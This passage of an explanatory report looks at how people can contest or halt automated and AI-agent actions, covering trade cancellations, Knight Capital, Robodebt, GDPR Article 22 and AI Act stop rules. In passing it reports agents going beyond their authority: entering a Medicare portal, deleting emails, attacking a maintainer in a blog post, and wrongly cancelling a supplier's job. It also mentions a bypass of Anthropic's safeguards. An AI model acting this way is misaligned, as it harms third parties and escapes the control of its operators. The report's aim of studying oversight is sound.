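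Sellers just inside the threshold got nothing back. Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40 pm and returned to $40 by the close. Someone who sold at $15.50 during the crash would get the shares back, but someone who sold at $16.50 would lose $23.50 a share. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, so even sales at its lowest price were far from qualifying for cancellation. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

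Cancellation also hurt some people who had behaved sensibly. Imagine a trader who bought 100 of those shares at $15 and resold them a few minutes later at $35. The exchanges would cancel her purchase but not her sale, because its price was only 12.5% below $40. She would then owe 100 shares she didn't have. Buying them at $40 would cost $4,000, against the $3,500 she received, so her apparent $2,000 profit would become a $500 loss.

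The exchanges chose the 60% cancellation threshold after the crash, so a trader couldn't have known during it which of her trades would stand. Traders told CFTC and SEC staff that this kind of uncertainty affects their willingness to trade at all. If buyers stay away because they fear cancellation, prices fall further, and more trades take place at prices bad enough to be cancelled.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

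Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had a much clearer error and got much less relief. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. The old code on that server included a disused function, and the new software used the same switch that had once turned it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped the program from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the function since.

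On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of orders to the market, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

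Knight had more warning than most parties in the recent agent cases. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched an unusually large position build up in one account. Because that account collected trades from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. They tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market, and made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which set off the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

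The New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). The exchange's notice, quoted by NPR (2012), covered trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 am at prices at least 30% away from the day's opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) gives a cut-off of $4.68 for Wizzard Software, which implies an opening price of $3.60. The share briefly traded above $14, so some of those trades were easy to classify as mistakes.

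Most of Knight's trades stood because their prices were fairly ordinary. Its loss averaged about $115 a trade. Knight's mistake was making too many trades, but the rule covered only the price of each one. Even among the 37 most affected stocks, where Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by over 10%, few came near the 30% threshold.

Knight wanted to cancel more of the trades to limit its losses, but the SEC kept to the rules it had introduced after the flash crash, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, was citing a Wall Street Journal report. Schapiro said in a statement a few days after the malfunction that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty (quoted in CMS's *SEC*, 2012).

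That certainty is the main argument for finality, the principle that a completed trade stays completed. Suppose a pension fund sold shares to Knight at 9:45 am and used the money to buy others at 9:50. If an exchange undid the first trade that afternoon, the fund would have its old shares back and no money to pay for the new ones. It could sell the old shares again, but perhaps at a lower price. A general right to cancel would also have let Knight keep any accidental trades that made money and cancel the rest, at the expense of people who could not have known that its orders were accidental.

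Keeping trades final protected some investors more than others. The SEC found that Knight's trades moved market prices, so some people got better prices than they otherwise would have and others got worse ones. If Knight's buying pushed a share 8% above its normal price, an investor who bought it from someone other than Knight had no claim against the seller and probably never knew why the price was high. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule requiring brokers to control their access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

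### Pauses before a trade and cancellations after it

US regulators and exchanges responded to the flash crash by trying to prevent absurd prices, so that they would have fewer trades to cancel. They first introduced a short pause in any covered stock whose price moved sharply. The pause was meant to give buyers time to arrive and the market time to find a reasonable price, as the SEC explained in August 2010. Since 2013, exchanges have replaced those pauses with price bands, which work like this during regular trading hours:

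1. A central system calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, normally 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares.
3. Exchanges refuse to carry out any trade outside the band.
4. If the market gets stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for at least five minutes.
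5. Trading resumes with an auction, which gathers orders and looks for one price at which to match them.

A separate circuit breaker halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the session. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. In May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the crash did not reach.

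Exchanges can still cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. A broker that belongs to the exchange must normally file a request within 30 minutes of the trade, so an ordinary investor has to reach her broker before then. An exchange officer generally decides within another 30 minutes, and must do so before regular trading opens the next day. The exchange can also start a review itself. Either side can appeal to a panel within 30 minutes of hearing the decision. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, decides whether to cancel trades made off the exchanges.

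The officer compares the price with a reference price, usually the last one before the trade. It must differ by at least this much:

| Reference price | In regular hours, where no price band applies | Before or after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

Since 2022, exchanges have generally refused to review trades made in regular hours if price bands applied, because the bands should already have blocked the worst prices. They make exceptions when a technical fault lets a trade through outside the band.

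Suppose a large company's share has averaged $100, so its band runs from $95 to $105. A firm's faulty program starts dumping shares and sells 1,000 at $95, the lowest price the band allows. Buyers hold back, so trading pauses, and the firm has five minutes to find the fault and switch the program off. Trading resumes at $99. The firm has lost $4,000 on those shares and can't get it back, but without the band it might have sold thousands more at $60.

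If the same program fails at 5:00 pm instead, no price band protects the firm. The program sells 1,000 shares at $90, 10% below the last price of $100 and beyond the 6% threshold. If the firm files by 5:30, the officer can cancel the trade, returning the shares to the firm and $90,000 to the buyer. If the shares sold at $95, only 5% below the last price, the trade stands and the firm loses $5,000 even if it files on time.

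A cancellation can be this simple partly because buyers and sellers of US shares don't exchange shares and money until the next business day. At 5:30 the trade has been agreed but not settled, so neither side has to recover anything from the other.

### What regulators have said about AI in trading

Newer AI systems could make the old problems harder to foresee. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Pauses would still slow such a crash, but they work by giving traders with a different view time to step in. There may be fewer of these traders, and a five-minute pause may achieve less if the same models return afterwards with the same orders.

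FINRA dealt with AI agents more directly in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It told brokers that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning could make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should supervise and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

This is sensible, but Knight's case suggests caution about leaving firms to judge their own controls. The market access rule already applied in 2012. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its systems and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned.

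The cancellation rules would also do little for someone whose AI agent misunderstood her. If she asks it to buy 100 shares and it buys 1,000 at the market price, the trade stands because the price is correct. The exchange doesn't consider what she told the agent, whereas a consumer disputing a card payment at least has a chance to argue about her instructions.

### What carries over to other agents

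An exchange can settle these disputes within an hour because it already has most of what a complainant usually has to look for. Only members can send it orders, so it knows which firm is on each side. It keeps both firms' trades in one record, accurate to a fraction of a second, and both firms have already agreed to accept its decision. The officer can measure the error by comparing two prices, without working out what anyone intended.

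Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had the agent's account name, but no member firm was responsible for the account. OpenAI held the records of its agent's visit to the Medicare portal, and Services Australia had no shared record to check them against. Most importantly, there is no reference price for an insulting post or a lost place in a gym class, so someone has to judge whether the action was wrong, which takes longer than comparing two prices.

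The 30-minute deadline would be a poor model for most agents' actions. It is fair to brokers, who watch their trades all day and expect to hear about them at once, and it lets the other party rely on a trade soon afterwards. But someone who doesn't know that an agent has acted, such as the roofer who fell in the supplier rankings without being told, would in effect have no right to object. A longer deadline would leave third parties uncertain for longer. The airline, for example, might have to keep a cancelled seat empty in case the passenger complained.

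The pauses should be easier to apply to AI agents, because a platform can impose one without identifying anybody or judging what they meant. An email service could block deletions for five minutes after an unusual burst of them, whether a person or an agent was responsible. The Meta director whose agent deleted over 200 emails could have used those minutes to reach her computer. Someone clearing out an old inbox on purpose would have to wait, but that seems a minor inconvenience. The service would have to count deletions together, because each of the agent's deletions looked ordinary on its own, as did most of Knight's 4 million trades.

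## Australia's automated welfare debts

Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money back from current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. It repeated the same error for hundreds of thousands of people over four years. For most of that time it corrected the error one person at a time, whereas US exchanges had used a single rule to cancel thousands of trades after the flash crash. The department later became Services Australia, the agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered in 2026.

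Robodebt used software that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent. But the record of how people challenged it is unusually complete, because a tribunal, the Federal Court and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) all examined the scheme.

### How averaging produced the debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, but employers report a total to the tax office, often for a whole financial year. The department's software compared the fortnightly figures with these totals, and the department wrote to people whose figures didn't match. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

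Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $16,900 and gives the whole year as the period. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to $650 each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of

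*($650 − $150) × 0.5 × 13 = $3,250.*

The department then adds a 10% "recovery fee" and asks her for $3,575. She owes nothing.

If she had actually earned $650 every fortnight and reported none of it, she would have owed the same sum. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income varies.

Replying to the letter could also lead to a wrong debt. According to the overview of the commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings. The woman's total was correct, so she might well have confirmed it. The software would then have averaged it, which nobody had warned her about.

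### An unlawful rule and a great many letters

The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. But the averaging was deliberate, and the software would still have billed the woman for $3,575 if it had no bugs. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that how the government assessed income would not change.

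Here too, automation was only partly to blame. In 2015 officials ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme, which used the same tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. Automation let officials apply the unlawful rule to far more people, with fewer staff who might notice that the results were wrong.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detail. One question to the woman's employer would have shown that she left halfway through the year. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. That was 52 times the old rate, though the figures aren't quite comparable because a notice only started a case.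 The department also designed the new process to need as little of its officers' time as possible. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion, according to the commission's overview. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives slightly higher sums and counts about 433,000 people with unlawful debts, an average debt of roughly $4,100. Some had been overpaid, but income averaging couldn't establish by how much.

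### Why few people reached the tribunal

Anyone who received a debt could ask for a review, and later go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set the debt aside. But Robodebt had shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Previously, officers had gathered evidence that a debt existed. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients were reluctant to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

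Many people never got as far as looking for payslips. The department sent letters to the addresses it had on file, which could be years out of date for former recipients. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, infers from this that about 60% of planned cases would end in debts that were probably wrong. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department had left its compliance division's phone number off the first letters to push people online, and the debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated.

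Collection could start before anyone had reviewed the debt. People still on benefits had 28 days from the debt notice to arrange repayments, after which the department automatically withheld part of their benefit. The department could also order the tax office to hand over a person's refund, or a bank their savings, and the software generated most of those orders. Unlike a credit card customer, who can keep disputed money while the card issuer investigates, someone on benefits could lose part of their income while still looking for payslips.

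Justice Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in around 114. That is about one ruling on averaging for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. Nearly four-fifths of those rulings favoured the recipient's argument. People with strong cases were presumably more likely to appeal, so the rest might not have done as well, but the low number of appeals was clearly poor evidence that everyone else agreed with their debts. Because so few people appealed, the tribunal also avoided a backlog that might have alerted someone to a wider problem.

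### Winning a case without stopping the system

In March 2017 a tribunal member, Professor Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a person had been overpaid. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it questions of law. The department didn't attend, and its written submissions didn't consider whether averaging was lawful. It later concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his decision, but it kept averaging and didn't tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases.

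The department treated other rulings against it in much the same way. It did what the tribunal ordered for the person who had appealed, which could mean finding better evidence and recalculating the debt, but it didn't change the software. It could correct a case by settling what one person owed, but to stop the system it would have had to accept that averaging couldn't prove anyone's debt. Carney had found this but had no power to impose the finding on other cases.

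Secrecy made this easier, because first-level hearings were private, with only the applicant present, and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. Other people with averaged debts couldn't cite Carney's ruling because they had no way of knowing about it. If the department had appealed to the tribunal's second level, the result would usually have been public. Kyrou quotes an internal department recommendation from May 2018 not to challenge one ruling, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

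The department argued in its defence that tribunal members disagreed, and the 114 decisions in its favour show that they did. But such disagreement is a good reason to ask a higher body for an answer. Over about six years, 431 rulings questioned income averaging. While the question went unresolved, the department, at 20,000 notices a week, could send that many letters in under four hours.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could examine the scheme as a whole and did so in early 2017. He reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The commission found that the two departments had misled his office about the scheme's legality, and that ministers then cited his report against their critics. He had relied on the departments for evidence about their own scheme, much as Services Australia later relied on OpenAI's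 account of the Medicare intrusion.

### Two court cases, refunds and a second settlement

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging couldn't establish a debt for someone whose income varied. Rather than defend averaging in court, the department used other evidence to recalculate Masterton's debt as nil. According to the commission, the department hoped this would end the case. Ending it would avoid a ruling on averaging that could affect everyone else's debts.

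In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar view, and the government settled the second case, *Amato*. The settlement included a court declaration that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement was final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone. Recipients began a class action the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for the money it had taken, and the government then promised refunds.

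| Event | Date | Time since the scheme began in about July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass notices begin | September 2016 | 1 year 2 months |
| Carney's ruling | March 2017 | 1 year 8 months |
| Government stops relying on averaging alone | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Government promises refunds | May 2020 | 4 years 10 months |
| Court approves the first class action settlement | June 2021 | 5 years 11 months |
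| Court approves the second settlement | June 2026 | 10 years 11 months |
| Expected end of payments | July 2028 | 13 years |

Kyrou dates the scheme's end slightly later, to June 2020. By either date, it continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

One declaration could settle so many cases because every averaged debt depended on the same rule. A finding that an AI agent wrongly cancelled one person's booking may not show much about whether its next cancellation was also wrong, because no fixed rule connects the two cancellations. Someone would first have to work out whether they shared a cause, such as a faulty instruction or excessive permission.

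The first settlement paid recipients about $112 million. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen, and recipients used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The second settlement adds $475 million in compensation. People the government took money from can choose a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment if they think they are owed more.

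Recipients again bear the burden of proof for larger claims. One objector told the court that the settlement required people to prove harm from a time when many couldn't afford medical help or keep records. Beach approved it anyway, noting that the fixed payments suit people who lack evidence. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered, less than a third of the 433,000.

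The refunds show that money can be returned years later if the records survive, but people had already gone months without it. The commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the department claimed they owed debts. The second settlement covers those close to them who developed a psychiatric illness as a result, if the debt materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote that no sum could be adequate for the suffering the scheme caused.

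### Reform by late 2026

Australia has changed its tribunal more than its rules for automated decisions. The new tribunal, which replaced the old one in 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel a department to attend. Its president can send an important question to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally consider in similar cases. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal, thinks these powers would have forced the government to deal with Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that a department could still avoid a panel decision by settling, as the government did in *Amato*, although that settlement at least came with a declaration.

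The commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and public access to the rules and algorithms. It wanted Services Australia to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The framework still didn't exist when independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill for one on 7 September 2026, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). By then, the government had given the Attorney-General the job of developing one, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

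From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate and the personal information they use, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. This should help lawyers and researchers find such systems, but it would have done little for someone whose debt notice went to an old address, because a person can't learn from a privacy policy that software has made a decision about her.

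The government has shown that it can suspend an automated system while it looks for faults. In October 2026, Brookes reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some automated welfare penalties would resume, more than two years after officials began suspending them over computer errors and failures to follow policy. The employment department said it was making the necessary changes to its systems and training. Advocates replied that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

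Since November 2025, aged care assessors have had to use a tool that decides how much support a person qualifies for, and they can't override it even when they believe the result is wrong. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower class of support. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill that would let assessors override the tool, but the lower house has not yet voted on it.

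## Legal rights to contest automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. In some cases it also lets the person demand that a human reconsider. People billed under Robodebt had no comparable right and relied on the ordinary rules for reviewing welfare decisions. The GDPR's examples of fully automated decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human involvement. Each is a decision about one applicant, whereas an AI agent may affect several people while completing a task for someone else.

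### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision isn't solely automated if a person was meaningfully involved. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a clerk who routinely approves the software's answer doesn't count.

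Legal effects include losing a contract or a benefit. An effect is similarly significant if it seriously changes someone's circumstances or choices, as a refusal of credit can. Losing a place on a gym waiting list would probably be too minor, and losing a seat on a flight might or might not qualify. Only individuals have this right, so companies such as PocketOS and Hugging Face could not have used it.

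Software may still decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

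The GDPR's explicit right to contest applies to automated decisions that the regulation allows. If none of the exceptions to its ban on solely automated decisions applies, the organisation should not have let software decide, and the person can complain to a data protection authority, go to court or claim compensation. These remedies may be more powerful than asking the organisation for a human reviewer, but they are usually slower.

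The organisation must answer a request within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex or the organisation has received many requests. Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision in the meantime.

### Two rulings about credit scores

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could question only the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

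In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the credit agency might instead show how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

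That kind of explanation suits a scoring model, because someone can change one input and recalculate the score. An agent given slightly different information might act very differently, so a claim about what it would have done is partly a guess. A log of what the agent read and did would be better evidence, although it might contain other people's data.

### Whether Article 22 has changed

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but no amendment had been adopted by late November 2026. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made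 it.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned that the proposed change to Article 22 could make automation lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it (interview in Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). The member states' governments seem to have shared some of that concern. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the change had disappeared from the first compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate.

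According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a second compromise in April kept the prohibition but brought back the looser test of necessity in a recital, an explanatory passage before the law's articles. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A June list of the compromise's simplification measures, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), included no change to Article 22.

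The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

A looser test of necessity would let organisations leave more decisions entirely to software, but those relying on the contract exception would still have to offer human intervention and a way to contest each decision.

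### The AI Act's stop button

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its provider intends it for a listed use, such as recruitment or education. Under the Act, the organisation using the system is the "deployer", which corresponds to an agent's operator.

| Article | What it provides | Who can act on it |
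|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | A way to interrupt the system, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state | The person the deployer has assigned to oversee it |
| 26(5) | A duty to monitor the system, and to suspend its use and report it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | The person affected |

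The Omnibus changes to the AI Act moved faster than those to the GDPR, and the EU adopted them on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The AI Act changes postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării și interzice aplicațiile* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, employment and border control, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys.

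Article 86's start date is less clear because the article is in a different chapter. Under the Act's general timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems appear to have been postponed with the other duties. Anyone relying on it before December 2027 would probably have to argue first that it can already apply.

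*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. It also finds that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when someone puts it into use, and that responsibility can be divided neatly among the companies involved. Both assumptions fit poorly when an agent picks up new tools during a task.

Even for a high-risk agent, none of these three articles lets an affected party stop or reverse the agent's actions. Suspending its use under Article 26(5) could prevent further mistakes but would not restore a booking the agent had already cancelled.

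### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions have applied since 5 February 2026. They allow organisations to take most significant decisions by software alone, and keep the strict limits mainly for sensitive data. Organisations that take such decisions must give people information about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome.

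This gives an affected party less power to object to the use of software at all, but a stronger claim to be told about a decision that software has made about her, so whether she is better off depends on what she needs. Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. The backup would have kept the roofer's photographs for only 30 days after the agent deleted them, so an acknowledgement within the deadline could still have come too late to recover them.

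Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered "consequential decisions" about education, employment, financial services, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. After an adverse decision, a person would have been able to get an explanation, correct the data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued in April to block the law. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law that keeps explanations, corrections and a form of human review, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

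The Colorado list covers many of the decisions that matter most to people, but not decisions about a flight, a waiting list or a blog post. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so a person whose appeal an operator ignores can't sue under it to get the decision reviewed.

### An agent that takes forty steps

Suppose the housing association that hires the roofer is in an EU country, and tells an office agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent takes forty steps:

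| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | Reads invoices, emails and tenants' complaints |
| 21 | Scores each supplier's reliability, and counts two complaints about a different roofer against her |
| 22–30 | Compares prices |
| 31 | Moves her from second to ninth on the list for invitations to bid |
| 32–39 | Cancels the job she had booked for Tuesday and gives it to another firm |
| 40 | Sends the housing manager a summary |

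The cancellation is the easiest step to call a decision, because it ends an agreement. The move down the list affects her only when the association next invites bids, though losing a main customer could be significant enough to count. Under *SCHUFA*, the score could count too, since both later steps depended on it. But in *SCHUFA* one company calculated the score and another used it, and the Court wanted to prevent a situation in which neither was responsible. Here the association is responsible for all forty steps, so a court might treat them as a single decision.

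The roofer would do best to contest both the cancellation and the faulty score. If she gets only the cancellation reversed, the agent may use the score against her again. Correcting the score alone would still leave her without work on Tuesday.

The manager's summary doesn't make this a human decision, because it arrived after the agent had acted. If the manager had approved a plan to "update the supplier list" after step 30, the association could claim human involvement, but the claim would be weak if the plan omitted the roofer and the complaints.

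The agent processed data about her, the tenants and the roofer the complaints were really about. Because she trades under her own name, information about her business is information about her. If she had set up a company, the association could argue that the agent had scored the company and that she had no rights under Article 22.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it might not apply to the woman who asked an agent to move her flight. It would apply to the airline, but the airline could argue that a customer had cancelled the booking and that its own software had made no decision. Her colleague might then have lost his seat through an automated action even though no one had made an automated decision about him in the legal sense.

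The association decides why and how to use the roofer's data, so it must tell her that it makes automated decisions of this kind and give her meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences. A paragraph in a privacy notice for suppliers might satisfy that duty, even if she received it a year earlier. Article 22 doesn't require the association to tell her after step 31 that she is now ninth. If the AI Act's high-risk rules applied, Article 26(11) would require the association to tell her that it was using a high-risk system on her. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Omnibus also set fixed dates for that duty.

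Those rules might apply to a product sold for choosing contractors, because the listed uses include access to self-employment. They probably wouldn't apply to a general office agent that happened to rank suppliers, because classification depends largely on what the provider intended the system for.

Nothing automatically suspends the cancellation or the new ranking while the association reviews her objection. Suppose it keeps the old ranking for 90 days and she discovers the change on day 10. If she asks for an explanation, gets it a month later, then contests the decision and waits another month, she will have an answer on about day 70. If the association takes the full three months for either request, the old ranking will be gone before she has an answer. If she sends both requests together, she will have an answer on about day 40, or about day 100 if the association takes three months.

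Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she can demand that the association stop using disputed data while it checks whether the data is accurate, and that it keep data she needs for a legal claim. The association might then have to keep the old ranking beyond day 90. But it would not have to move her back to second place while it checked, and she has to know about the change before she can make either demand. A court could order a temporary halt, but few roofers would go to court over one day's work.

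EU law gives stronger protection to people who work through delivery and ride-hailing apps. The Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A platform that suspends a worker's account must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

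The directive also covers decisions that software only supports, so the company running an app can't avoid review by having a manager click "approve". The directive works partly because the company already has its workers' names and contact details, just as the housing association had the roofer's address. An agent that deletes a stranger's booking may have only a reservation number and no way to contact that person.

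### Authority to stop and the ability to do it

A right to contest is more useful if someone can stop the agent from repeating the action during the review. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

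Preserving an agent's log matters to someone with a complaint because the log shows what the agent did. An operator that stops the agent by deleting the machine it runs on may delete the log too. A rule on restarting also matters, because without one the operator could restart the agent with the same permissions the same day.

Perez distinguishes the legal authority to stop a system from the technical ability to do so. Crane had the right to protect PocketOS's database, but Railway gave him no way to stop the deletion. Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its own servers, but had no authority to make OpenAI end the test runs. A law requiring a stop button would have helped Crane if it had applied to Railway. Hugging Face would have needed the authority to give orders to the agents' operator, and a way to find out who the operator was.

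Authority to restrict an AI system can cause harm when the technical means to apply the restriction narrowly are missing. In June 2026, the US government responded to a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards by ordering the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It contested the order, trained a filter to block the bypass method, and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Users who lost access were also affected, and they had even less say than Anthropic.

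People may also fail to use a stop available to everyone. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Massachusetts, where a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Riders passed the marked stop button, but nobody pressed it. He later died. An operator that gives every employee the power to halt an agent may still need to make one of them responsible for doing so.

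The count of seven understates what the law can do, since a court can use laws that never mention AI to order a company to stop using a system. Perez notes that the June order was an export-control measure, but the order also supports his complaint that nobody had settled in advance who could order a stop or on what evidence.

### Appeals against content moderation

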